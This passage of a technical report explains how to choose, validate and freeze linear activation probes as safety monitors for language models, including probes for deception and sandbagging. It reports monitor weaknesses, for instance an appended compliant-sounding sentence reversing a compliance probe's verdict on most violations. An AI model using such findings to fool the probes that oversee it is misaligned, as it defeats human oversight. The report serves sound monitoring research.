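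Pooling rules based on a maximum gave the best cross-validated scores for detecting security flaws in code, across all five models tested. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on pairs of Python functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and searched over layers, pooling rules and regularisation strengths for the setting with the highest AUROC for each model. The pooling options were the mean, the maximum, the last token and the maximum of rolling means. The best setting used the plain maximum for four models and the maximum of rolling means over 16 tokens for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B.

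This is consistent with a flaw often sitting in a line or two of an otherwise harmless function. If all four rules were equally good and the models independent, all five winners would use a maximum in only about one search in 30. But the models all read the same functions, so they aren't independent, and the evidence is weaker than that. The list of winners also doesn't show how much each won by.

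Settings that performed best on one dataset may not be the best on another. For one of Wiryadi's models, Devstral-Small, AUROC fell from 0.846 in cross-validation to 0.771 on functions from other software projects, a larger drop than most of the differences between pooling rules described here. On types of flaw absent from training, the five probes ranked the flawed function above its fixed version in 61–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. The maximum may not be the best pooling rule for these unseen types.

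Bajwa and Poesio similarly found that, within a single model, the best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data. They tested last-token, mean and attention pooling, each with two ways of fitting the probe, for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy.

### When a new format reverses the result

The last token did best in the compliance audit, but its performance depended on the order of the text. AUROC stayed at about 0.947 when Sadhu and colleagues reworded the instructions, shortened them to one line or added the chat template. When they put the rule after the case, so the text ended on the rule, AUROC fell to 0.668, well below the 0.853 that the mean over all tokens reached in the original order. The mean includes the case wherever it appears, so it could well work better than the last token on the reordered texts.

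Appending a single sentence that sounded compliant had a similar effect. The probe reversed its verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had caught, compared with 3.4% for the word-frequency classifier. A sentence with the opposite verdict at the start of the text had almost no effect. The probe evidently responds more to the tone of the most recent text than to the case as a whole.

In replies of about 1,000 tokens, an added ending moved the score about 1/22 as much as in the short cases, partly because the token limit cut the ending off in 19% of the replies.

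Hazenoot and colleagues found the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. They tried seven versions of the prompt around each governance sentence, from the bare sentence to a definition of the topic followed by a question. Across versions, accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points for last-token probes and by 0.6 to 2.4 points for mean-pooled probes, depending on the model. The model is more likely to gather its answer at the last token when the prompt ends with a question than when it is a bare sentence.

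An experiment from September 2026 tested whether a change of format affects two pooling rules differently. The researcher trained probes on 287 honest and deceptive role-play replies and tested them on 912 multiple-choice answers, some of which came from sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One probe averaged activations over the whole response and the other over its last four tokens. Both read Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at about a quarter of its depth. The model had not written the answers, so the probes measured how it processed existing text.

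The researcher then replaced each answer with a template, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option chosen. The main measure was how much more this changed AUROC under one rule than under the other. The researcher fixed it before analysing this model, having chosen the four-token window on a different one:

| Tokens averaged | Original answers | Template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
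| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differed by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The difference was still 0.395 after the researcher corrected an error in how the code assembled some of the training replies.

The original score was 0.221 because the probe mostly ranked honest answers above deceptive ones, so flipping its sign would have given 0.779. With the template, the score was 0.428, which is close to chance. Neither rule produced a working detector in the new format, so the rise is not an improvement in the usual sense.

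Part of the result may follow from the template's length of about ten tokens. In a template this short, the two pooling rules read much of the same text, and the gap between their scores shrank from 0.356 to 0.043. For the gap to shrink, the lower score had to rise or the higher one had to fall, but this doesn't explain why both ended up near 0.4. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of pooling at scoring time, because the researcher trained each probe with its own pooling rule, which gave the two probes different weights.

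The researcher lists further reasons for caution. The experiment used only one template, which also removed the reasoning that the sandbagging labels were based on. The test model belongs to the same family as the one used to choose the window, and the researcher had already used it in an earlier study. In an exploratory run on Gemma-2-9B, the template hardly changed the result for the whole response.

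The most serious problem is that a question's source dataset alone predicts its label with an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe could score far from 0.5 by reacting to the question's subject. The opposite changes also appeared within each source dataset, but one dataset had only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones. The experiment is good evidence that the two set-ups react differently to the template, but weak evidence about how either one detects deception.

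It also shows a limit of variance analyses like the one on deception probes. Changing the format raised one probe's AUROC by 0.207 and lowered the other's by 0.192. These changes nearly cancel, so the average effect of format accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance across the four AUROC values in the table. About 62% comes from the interaction between format and pooling rule, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. In the analysis by Natarajan and colleagues, the 0.6% of variance attributed to tokens would not include any interaction between tokens and another choice. Such an interaction could be part of the 23.6% that the four choices left unexplained.

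These results suggest that a last-token probe is most at risk when the new format puts meaningful text between the evidence and the token the probe reads. In the compliance audit, fixed template tokens did little harm, while a rule or an extra sentence did a lot. A mean-pooled probe is less sensitive to changes at the end but more sensitive to added length. The sandbagging result suggests that a format that rewrites the whole response can shift results for both kinds of probe in directions that are hard to predict. Before relying on the ranking, a developer can test for sensitivity to the ending by rescoring the same cases with a different one, and for sensitivity to length by adding irrelevant text at the start.

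## Running a site comparison under rules fixed in advance

When sites nearly tie and a new format can reverse their order, a researcher who sees the scores first can make almost any site win. Switching the metric, dropping an awkward dataset or tuning a favourite for longer may be enough, and none of these requires bad faith. A declaration, a short document that fixes the rules before anyone compares scores, prevents this. The steps are:

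1. Write the hypothesis, naming the property, the event the monitor must precede and the kind of text it will process.
2. List every candidate site and every token that no site may read.
3. Choose one primary metric, at the false-alarm rate the monitor will face.
4. Split the data by source into training, site selection, threshold and final test sets.
5. Give every site the same tuning budget.
6. State how to break ties and which result would mean that there is no monitor.
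7. Train the probes, choose the site, set the threshold, and only then open the final test, once.

### Choosing the metric

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use. In the compliance audit by Sadhu and colleagues, the probe had an AUROC of 0.952 and the word-frequency classifier had one of 0.896, which look fairly close. At thresholds that caught 95% of violations, the probe raised false alarms on 16% of compliant cases and the word-frequency classifier on 43%.

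The acceptable false-positive rate depends on how many requests the service receives and how many alarms its staff can review. If a service receives 50,000 requests a day and staff can review about 500 alarms, the false-positive rate can be about 1%. A suitable primary metric is then recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful requests the probe catches at that threshold. Tyagi and Heimersheim report this measure alongside AUROC.

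Measuring performance at a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless examples. With only 100, a single high-scoring text determines the 1% threshold, while with 4,000 the threshold depends on the top 40. The results can include other metrics, but only the primary metric is used to choose the site.

### Splitting the data

Sadhu and colleagues used 40% of each area's data to fit the direction and 20% each to choose the layer, set the threshold and run the final test. The threshold needs its own data because the chosen site may have won partly through luck, with unusually low scores on the harmless selection texts. A threshold set on those texts would then be too low and cause extra false alarms later.

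Splitting by source puts all texts from one dataset, template or conversation in the same set. Otherwise the probe can score well on the test by recognising near-copies of its training texts. In the audit, 68% of test cases shared a rule with a training case. Removing those test cases left the average AUROC about the same (0.962, against 0.956 before), but in one area, fundamental rights, it fell from 0.909 to 0.731. Only 31 cases remained in that area, so the drop could be partly chance.

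Related examples also have to stay in the same set. Ben-Ami and colleagues held out whole videos and kept matched examples in the same fold. Each set should contain harmful and harmless texts from the same kinds of source. Otherwise a probe can learn to detect the source instead of harmfulness, as could have happened in the sandbagging experiment.

Nested cross-validation is an alternative when there is too little data for four sets. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) describes a version with five outer and five inner folds. For each outer fold, the best method is chosen by cross-validation on the remaining data, using the inner folds, and then tested on the outer fold. With 36 sites, this takes 5 × 5 × 36 = 900 fits before refitting the chosen sites, which requires little compute for linear probes.

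*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that nested cross-validation evaluates the selection procedure rather than one particular classifier, and that it can't correct wrong labels or outer folds that share sources. The procedure may also select different sites in different outer folds, but a developer has to deploy one.

With only a handful of harmful examples, even a comparison under fixed rules may require too much data. Tyagi and Heimersheim used fixed default settings in their main experiments because a developer with so few harmful examples could not spare any for validation. In that situation, it is better to take one site from earlier work than to run a comparison with too few examples to distinguish the sites.

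### Giving every site the same chance

Choosing layers with only one of the pooling rules being compared can decide the result in that rule's favour. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) picked the five best layers using the average over tokens, then tested other pooling rules at only those layers. The average won. It may well be the best rule, but the last token wasn't tested at layers chosen for it. Bajwa and Poesio also chose their layer with mean-pooled activations, which could favour the mean over the other rules they tested.

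Their layer rule is otherwise a good example of a rule to declare in advance. They took the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, computed on training data alone, so the choice could not bias results on the evaluation sets. A researcher comparing pooling rules should apply such a layer rule separately to each pooling rule, with the same training examples, regularisation strengths and number of random starts.

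A declaration can also set conditions that a site must meet before its score counts. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) did this when probing for motives. A layer qualified only if its probe separated the motive's texts from other texts on unseen events and an irrelevant sentence did not change the probe's reading. For competitiveness, the probe also had to avoid treating a sentence that denied the motive as a sign of it.

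### What choosing the best site costs

The score of the best site is usually too high, because a search favours sites with lucky errors. To estimate by how much, start with the uncertainty of one score. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives the standard error of an AUROC of A, measured on p positive and n negative examples:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (p − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (pn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

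With 100 examples per class and a true AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.023.

Suppose that many sites are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal. Values in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) imply that the best of 50 will look about 2.25 standard errors better than it is. For 60 sites the figure is 2.32 standard errors, or about 0.05 in AUROC, so the winner would appear to have an AUROC of 0.95 if every site's true value were 0.90.

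Real sites are not independent. They read the same texts, so a batch of easy examples raises all their scores together. That shared luck doesn't help one site beat another. If every pair of sites has errors with correlation ρ, the extra gain from picking the winner shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Equally good sites | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
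| 12 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 36 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| 60 | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.023 |

Viakhirev and colleagues chose among eight ways of prompting one language model, using 64 test questions in total. When all eight prompting methods were tested on the same 64 questions, the winner's reported accuracy was 3.09 points too high on average. When each method had its own eight questions, the winner's accuracy was 18.87 points too high on average. Part of this gap comes from the number of questions, since using 64 instead of eight cuts the standard error by a factor of 2.8. A site comparison should likewise score every site on the same examples.

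Choosing the wrong candidate is a separate problem from the inflated score. With shared questions, the chosen prompt's true accuracy was only 0.44 points below that of the best prompt. A final test corrects the inflated score but can't recover this loss. Only more selection data or fewer candidates would reduce it.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which layer to probe in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer by its test score gave a result 0.034 higher on average than choosing it on validation data, and 0.191 higher in the worst case. It also changed whether the best layer beat the output layer in nine of 36 comparisons. These differences overstate the effect of luck, because part of them comes from validation data picking a worse layer.

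Small samples make the problem worse. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites earlier work in which the inflation grew with the size of the search and was most severe with samples in the low hundreds, a common size in probing. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to predict from 200 reasoning attempts whether a model would ever finish. The best of 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.608. They also subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so even a useless probe would score at least 0.5. Under that rule, the best of 28 independent useless probes would score about 0.60 on a sample of this size. Correlation between neighbouring layers lowers that figure, but without a measured null the layer sweep alone is weak evidence.

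By contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found differences between ordinary and nested cross-validation of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. But the ordinary version used a fixed setting rather than the best of many, so the comparison could not measure how much picking the top score would have added.

### Why a random direction scored 0.714

A final test removes the inflation caused by lucky errors. It doesn't make 0.5 the right comparison for a searched probe, as Sadhu and colleagues found with a selection null. They built it as follows:

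1. Draw a random direction in place of the trained one.
2. Score the layer-selection texts with it at all 17 layers, counting the embeddings as one, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC.
3. Measure its AUROC at that layer on the test texts.
4. Repeat with 200 random directions and average the results.

The average was 0.714, although none of these directions had learned anything from the labels and the test texts were new.

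The reason is that a random direction can separate the classes a little, depending on which way it points. Suppose compliant and violating texts have very different activations. At any given layer, a random direction may then have a true AUROC of 0.65 or 0.35. Without a search, the average AUROC is 0.5. With two independent layers to choose from, at least one is at 0.65 three times out of four, so the average AUROC at the chosen layer rises to 0.575. With 17 layers, there is almost always one at 0.65. The separation at that layer is real, so it appears again in the test data.

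This also explains why more data may not help. Sadhu and colleagues expected the null to fall towards 0.5 in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training pairs, but it levelled off. On film-review sentiment, it was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs.

A null from one experiment can't be used in another. On the same compliance task, a random direction scored 0.775 after going through the larger search used for a refusal direction. The refusal direction scored 0.863, so its advantage over the random direction was 0.089, much smaller than its advantage over 0.5. On other data, consisting of true and false statements or film reviews, random directions that went through a search scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

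A probe with an AUROC of 0.952 on untouched test data should rank similar new texts about that well. Sadhu and colleagues' conclusion that absolute probe scores are inflated is therefore too strong if it means that the probe would do worse in use. The null matters for the claim that training found a direction with a special connection to compliance, which should be judged by comparing 0.952 with the null's 0.714.

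The random directions also give a p-value. If r of R random directions score at least as high as the trained probe, then

p = (r + 1) / (R + 1)

With 200 directions, the smallest possible value is about 0.005.

### Controls that need no trained site

Every control should go through the same data splits as the real probes, and through the same search wherever it has settings to choose:

| Control | How to build it | What a high score suggests |
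|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels in every set, then run the full search | Duplicates across the splits, or an error in the code |
| Bag of words | Train a classifier on word frequencies | The wording alone gives the label away |
| Length only | Rank the texts by number of tokens | The classes differ in length |
| First token only | Train the probe on the BOS token, which is the same in every prompt | The code reads the wrong token, or the two classes went through different processing |

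The control's result depends on which labels the researcher shuffles. If all the labels are random, including those in the test set, the expected AUROC is 0.5. If only the training labels are random, the search can still find a layer where the resulting direction happens to separate the test classes, so the control becomes another kind of selection null.

Even with a full shuffle, the baseline AUROC is worth measuring rather than assuming to be 0.5. In nine tests of their probe for video evidence, Ben-Ami and colleagues shuffled labels within groups of related examples. The resulting AUROC was between 0.484 and 0.524 in eight tests, but 0.578 in the other. In that test, comparing the probe with 0.5 would have overstated its advantage.

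The strongest simple control can be an unexpected one. In the audit, a direction fitted to film-review sentiment reached an average AUROC of 0.914 on regulatory violations and was the best simple baseline in 14 of 20 areas. Comparing the compliance probe only with word frequencies, which reached 0.896, would have made the probe look more impressive. Jeon and colleagues add another useful control, the same model before any training. For half of their models, the untrained version's activations gave results as good as the trained version's on sleep and emotion tasks.

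### Comparing two sites on the same examples

The uncertainty of a difference between two sites depends on how their errors are correlated:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ · SE(A) · SE(B)

If both scores have a standard error of 0.023, their difference has a standard error of 0.032 when the errors are independent and about 0.014 when their correlation ρ is 0.8. Treating the scores as independent would discard most of the precision gained from shared examples.

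A paired bootstrap accounts for the correlation automatically. The researcher draws a new sample of examples from the test set, with replacement, and computes

Δ = metric(A) − metric(B)

for both sites on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. If examples come in families, such as variants of one template, the researcher should draw whole families, because ten variants contain less information than ten unrelated texts.

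Tests across a whole sweep need the same care. Oladri and colleagues compared probes with a text-based baseline at nine points in the same 200 reasoning attempts. The probe was ahead at eight of them, but the nine results aren't independent because they share their examples. A permutation test that swapped the probe and the baseline at all nine points together gave a p-value of 0.063 for the average advantage of 0.035, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

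When a study makes many separate claims, some will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m:

p < 0.05 / m

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used it to check a sweep over up to 49 layers. The weakest main result, an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, was about 7.2 standard errors above 0.5 and passed easily. This rules out luck with the examples, but it doesn't show that a random direction would have done worse after the same search. Showing that requires a selection null.

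The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false claims among those that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ 0.05 · k / m

and accepts the first k results.

Sadhu and colleagues used this correction in a rule they had fixed before their experiments. Their probe had to beat the best simple baseline significantly in at least 12 of 20 areas. It did so in 11, and they reported the failure. An earlier calculation had given 13, but a faulty filter had left out the sentiment baseline, and one area had passed because the computer rounded its corrected p-value from exactly 0.05 to 0.0499. A declaration should therefore list the baselines by name and specify whether a value equal to the limit passes.

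A correction for multiple comparisons is needed when passing any one of several tests would count as success, but not when a single probe has to pass all of them, because each added test then makes success harder.

### A worked comparison

The following example, with all its numbers, is invented. A developer wants to stop a chat model from completing harmful requests. The monitor may interrupt a reply after 32 tokens. The model has 28 layers, and the developer fills in this declaration:

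| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | On requests from new sources, a linear probe can detect harmful requests before the 33rd reply token |
| Positions | User text; turn boundary; first 32 reply tokens |
| Layers | Residual stream after layers 9, 14, 19 and 23 |
| Pooling rules | Last token; mean; maximum over token scores |
| Excluded tokens | BOS token, system text, reply tokens after the 32nd |
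| Primary metric | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Training set | Sources A–D: 800 harmful and 4,000 harmless requests |
| Site-selection set | Sources E–F: 400 harmful and 4,000 harmless |
| Threshold set | Source G: 4,000 harmless |
| Final test | Sources H–J: 500 harmful and 10,000 harmless |
| Tuning budget | Five regularisation strengths per site, compared by cross-validation within the training set |
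| Condition for every site | Recall of at least 0.60 on harmful requests that the model goes on to answer |
| Tie rule | Among sites within 0.03 of the best, take the one that finishes reading earliest, then the one with the fewest tokens, then the lowest layer |
| Controls | Shuffled labels, word frequencies, length, BOS token, 200 random directions |
| Too little data | Fewer than 300 harmful or 5,000 harmless requests left in the final test after removing duplicates |
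| No monitor | No site beats word frequencies by 0.05 on the selection set; or, in the final test, the 95% interval for recall extends below 0.70, the interval for false positives extends above 2%, or the interval for the gain over word frequencies includes zero |

The condition on answered requests guards against a probe that detects refusal instead of harmfulness. The tie margin is a practical judgement, since the developer would not wait for reply tokens if doing so caught fewer than three more harmful requests in every hundred.

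Three positions, four layers and three rules make 36 sites. These are their invented recall values on the selection set:

| Position | Pooling rule | Layer 9 | Layer 14 | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User text | Last token | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| User text | Mean | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| User text | Maximum | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Turn boundary | Last token | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
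| Turn boundary | Mean | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Turn boundary | Maximum | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| First 32 reply tokens | Last token | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| First 32 reply tokens | Mean | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| First 32 reply tokens | Maximum | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The word-frequency classifier reaches 0.60, and a baseline that uses only length reaches 0.03. Probes trained on shuffled labels and probes that read the BOS token catch at most 1% of harmful requests. When random directions go through the same search over 36 sites, 5% of them exceed 0.22.

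The mean over the reply tokens at layer 19 has the top score, 0.84. Three other sites score within 0.03 of it: the last token of the user text (the last instruction token) at layers 14 and 19, and the reply mean at layer 23. All four meet the condition on answered requests. The tie rule selects the last instruction token at layer 14, which has a recall of 0.82.

By choosing the simpler site, the developer gives up a lead of eight requests out of 400. The reply site caught 28 harmful requests that the chosen site missed, and missed 20 that the chosen site caught. A paired bootstrap interval for the difference in recall runs from −0.017 to 0.057, so the data can't show which site is better. Picking the best of 36 sites also tends to overstate the winner's recall. With 400 harmful requests, a recall near 0.82 has a standard error of 0.019. If all 36 sites were equally good and their errors had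 a correlation of 0.8, the winner would still look about 0.02 better than it is, which is about the size of the reply site's lead. The simpler site has a definite advantage, because it can block a request before the model writes anything.

The developer now sets the threshold so that 1% of the harmless requests in the threshold set exceed it, and runs the final test. The probe catches 395 of 500 harmful requests, a recall of 79% (interval 75% to 83%). It raises 130 false alarms on 10,000 harmless requests, a rate of 1.3% (interval 1.1% to 1.5%). The word-frequency classifier, with its threshold set the same way on the same data, catches 58% of the harmful requests, and the interval for the difference in recall is 16 to 26 percentage points. The probe meets all three conditions, so it qualifies as a monitor.

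The developer does not try the reply site on the final test, even out of curiosity. If it scored 0.83 there and the developer switched to it, the test would have been used for selection, and no untouched data would be left to check the new choice.

### A locked test that failed

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a similar procedure to test a real hypothesis and reported in November that the hypothesis had failed. Gemma-4-31B-it read the rules of a small maze-like graph and chose path A or B. A probe at the last prompt token had to pick, from six candidates, a state on the path the model did not choose. Each graph came in two versions with different answers, and the probe succeeded only if it got both right, so random guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

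There were two datasets, each with 300 families of related graphs. Sion used one for development and sealed the other, with a log of every access. The seal was procedural, so an administrator could have bypassed it, but not without departing from the protocol. The declaration fixed these points:

- **Search.** The grid had 17 layer readings, two probe sizes, four regularisation strengths and three random starts, or 408 fits. Together with the baselines, it could use at most 48 hours of processor time, and Sion could not choose from an unfinished grid.
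- **Ties.** The smaller probe won, then the one with stronger regularisation, then the earlier layer.
- **Sufficiency.** With fewer than 180 usable pairs or 100 families, the verdict would be "insufficient" whatever the scores.
- **Success.** The probe had to beat four baselines, each with a 95% interval entirely above zero, in a bootstrap that drew whole families.

The final test had 293 usable pairs from 200 families. The probe's accuracy was 0.020:

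| Baseline | Accuracy | Probe minus baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of the prompt's word embeddings | 0.000 | +0.020 | 0.007 to 0.038 |
| Same probe trained on shuffled targets, best of three | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.021 to 0.020 |
| Seven text features plus the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 | −0.220 to −0.129 |
| Identify other states, then eliminate them | 0.020 | +0.001 | −0.016 to 0.020 |

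The choice of baselines mattered as much as fixing the rules in advance. If the declaration had listed only the first baseline, the probe would have passed despite being less accurate than random guessing.

The sufficiency rule also made the failure easier to interpret, because it ruled out a shortage of examples as the cause. But the result applies only to this kind of probe and, as Sion stresses, doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

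### Whether fixed rules block discovery

Strict rules fixed in advance can force researchers to test a bad idea and ignore a better one, because nobody knows beforehand which tokens or methods will matter. Sion's study gives this objection some support. On the development data, the probe had already scored 0.030 against 0.156 for the text features. The protocol allowed no change of method at that stage, and the final test confirmed what the development data had suggested.

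Exploration can still continue on separate data. After the failure, Sion went back to the development set and found that the probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. The probe compared the model's activation with fixed embeddings of the candidate labels, which were a poor match. When Sion replaced them with activations from the prompt, accuracy on the unchosen state rose to about 0.69. But a control showed that a probe could find the chosen state and pick the remaining candidate. This control scored 0.818, so the original task could not show whether the model represented the unchosen path at all.

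Sion then designed a new task that blocked this shortcut and checked the statistics before collecting activations. Sion found that the planned success rule was wrong because it was based on a useless probe getting both versions of a graph right 25% of the time, when a probe that merely gave opposite answers to the two versions could reach 50%. Such a probe passed the rule in every simulation. With a corrected rule and a probe that passed its sensitivity checks, accuracy on the unchosen path was 0.521, where chance is 0.5, and the p-value was 0.18. Sion did not build another locked test because 600 new families would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small.

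The fixed rules allowed all of this work and only prevented Sion from presenting it as a confirmed result. Still, each new idea worth confirming needs a new test set, and harmful examples may be scarce. Two additions to a declaration reduce the waste of test data. The first is a sensitivity check on the development data, such as whether the probe can read a label that is certainly in the prompt. Sion's original probe would have failed this check. The second is a rule for stopping early, like the one in the worked example, which keeps a hopeless candidate from reaching the final test and leaves the sealed data for a better one.

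## Freezing the chosen site as a monitor

A final test result holds only for the exact reading that produced it. If a software update moves the probe by one token or gives it a vector from another point in the layer, the probe still returns a score, but the tested recall and false-alarm rate no longer apply. Before deployment, the developer needs a freeze record, a file that specifies everything the score depends on. It should include a few stored prompts with their token IDs, activations and scores, so that anyone can check whether the reading has changed.

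### What the record contains

| Item | Fault if it changes | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | The probe's direction no longer matches the property | AUROC falls on stored labelled texts |
| Tokenizer | Words split differently, so positions and activations change | A stored prompt gets different token IDs |
| Chat template | The probe reads a neighbouring token | The token at the reading position has the wrong neighbours |
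| Layer hook, before or after normalisation | The probe receives a different vector | New activations differ greatly from the stored ones |
| Token mask | BOS, padding or system text enters the pool | Scores vary with text length or padding |
| Truncation rule | The last token the probe reads is not the end of the text | Long texts score near chance, while short ones look normal |
| Pooling rule | Scores no longer fit the threshold | Misses or false alarms change with text length |
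| Weights, constant and standardisation | The score has the wrong sign or scale | AUROC drops to 1 minus its old value, or the alarm rate jumps |
| Threshold, and whether a score equal to it counts | The monitor runs at a different false-alarm rate | The alarm rate changes but AUROC does not |
| Numerical precision | Rounding changes borderline verdicts, or values overflow | A few verdicts flip, or scores are not valid numbers |

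Sion's locked maze test is a good example of such a record. It specifies the exact revision of Gemma-4-31B-it, the number format, the official chat template and the token where the probe reads. It also stores the final layer's activation before and after normalisation as separate entries. As a check, Sion reran 20 prompts and got activations identical to the last bit.

The layer hook, the code that copies activations out of the running model, is easy to get wrong when a probe moves from research software to a live service. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for running probes in live services, including those built on the serving engine vLLM. For Llama-type models, vLLM delays each layer's last addition to the residual stream and returns two vectors, with the MLP output first. Code that takes the first vector therefore gets the MLP output instead of the residual stream, an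 error about as large as the activation itself. To catch this, the library's release test runs the same prompt through vLLM and Hugging Face's software and allows a relative difference of at most 0.001 at every token.

The MLP output can be a good site, as the compliance audit showed. The fault arises when a developer trains the weights on one vector and applies them to the other. Khatri's example code reduces this risk by saving the layer, component and position with the weights and building the live configuration from the saved file.

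A wrong sign also causes no error message. Sadhu and colleagues gave high scores to compliant texts, whereas most of the detectors they compared gave them to violations. An automatic comparison with a reference calculation caught one such reversal during their work.

### A template that grows by one token

In the Llama prompt at the start of this report, the last instruction token is at position 22 of 27. The developer in the worked comparison has a probe that reads this token at layer 14. Suppose the developer's code finds the token by taking the sixth from the end. A template update then adds one token after the assistant header, such as a marker that opens a reasoning block. The prompt now has 28 tokens, so the probe reads position 23, the end-of-turn marker.

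The software raises no error, because the vector has the right size. The scores may look normal too, since the activation at position 23 can depend on the whole question. But the developer trained the weights for a different token, and the probe now reads closer to the positions where activations reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Recall could stay high on plainly worded requests, which the model refuses, and fall on harmful requests that it accepts. A test set with few accepted harmful requests would not reveal the problem.

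*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* had a similar fault. Its code took the last token of the prompt, which was a newline, and the probe trained there was accurate enough to hide the mistake. A frozen probe trained on another token would probably do worse if it were moved to the newline. The researchers fixed the fault by finding the last end-of-turn marker and stepping back one token. A freeze record should define the position in the same way, and the monitor should check on every request that the next token is the marker.

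The effect of a tokenizer change on a probe may depend on how close the changed tokens are to the reading position. *Latent Undertow* (2026) measured a related disturbance and found that a single typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. If splitting a word differently has a similar effect, a last-token probe is most at risk from changes near the end of the text.

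### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

A score from the last reply token, or from the mean over the whole reply, is available only after the reply ends. In Khatri's library, a probe set to read the last generated token never runs during streaming, because the last token can't be identified until generation stops. A monitor that has to interrupt the reply needs a score that updates after each token.

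For a mean, let s(t) be the score of reply token t and m(t) the running mean, with m(0) = 0:

m(t) = m(t−1) + [s(t) − m(t−1)] / t

For one head of an attention probe, let z(t) = q·h(t) and u(t) = v·h(t). Kramár and colleagues show that the head needs to keep only two numbers, the sum of the weights Z and the weighted mean A, which both start at 0:

Z(t) = Z(t−1) + exp(z(t))

A(t) = A(t−1) + [exp(z(t)) / Z(t)] · [u(t) − A(t−1)]

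Large values of z can make Z overflow, so in practice the code stores log Z. The work per token stays constant however long the reply is. A maximum of rolling means needs only the values in the current window and the highest mean so far.

Here are both running scores for a four-token reply, using the same values for each:

| Token | Value | Raw weight z | Running mean | Running attention-weighted mean |
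|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2.33 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.84 |

With a threshold of 4, the attention probe raises an alarm at token 3, although its score for the finished reply is below the threshold. A threshold set on finished replies would therefore cause extra false alarms.

The problem is worst at the start of a reply, where the mean covers few tokens. Suppose token scores in harmless replies are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 41% of replies then have a mean above 0.116 after four tokens, compared with 1% after 400. The developer should therefore choose a minimum number of tokens, record the highest running mean each harmless reply reaches from that point on, and set the threshold using those maxima.

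Training can also take streaming into account. A label usually covers a whole exchange, but a harmful reply may begin with harmless words, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving those words a low score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that averages scores over a sliding window in training and uses an exponential moving average in live use. Its training loss gives more weight to positions where the probe is more confident of harm, so a low score on a harmless opening adds little to the loss.

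The serving software can also change a running score. In one of Khatri's tests, a deliberately slow probe ran alongside the model, discarded readings when it fell behind, and processed only about half of the 1,008 activations. The freeze record should therefore state whether the monitor may skip tokens, and whether the reply continues or stops if the probe takes too long. In vLLM, the model generates at least one more token after the alarm before stopping.

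### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

A threshold chosen to give a 1% false-alarm rate on 1,000 harmless examples depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. A service with 50,000 harmless requests a day could get about 250 to 900 false alarms daily.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule that allows for this uncertainty. Take the highest score from each of m independent harmless conversations and sort these scores from highest to lowest. The threshold is the score at rank r, where r is the largest number for which

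P(X ≥ r) ≥ 0.95, with X ~ Binomial(m, α)

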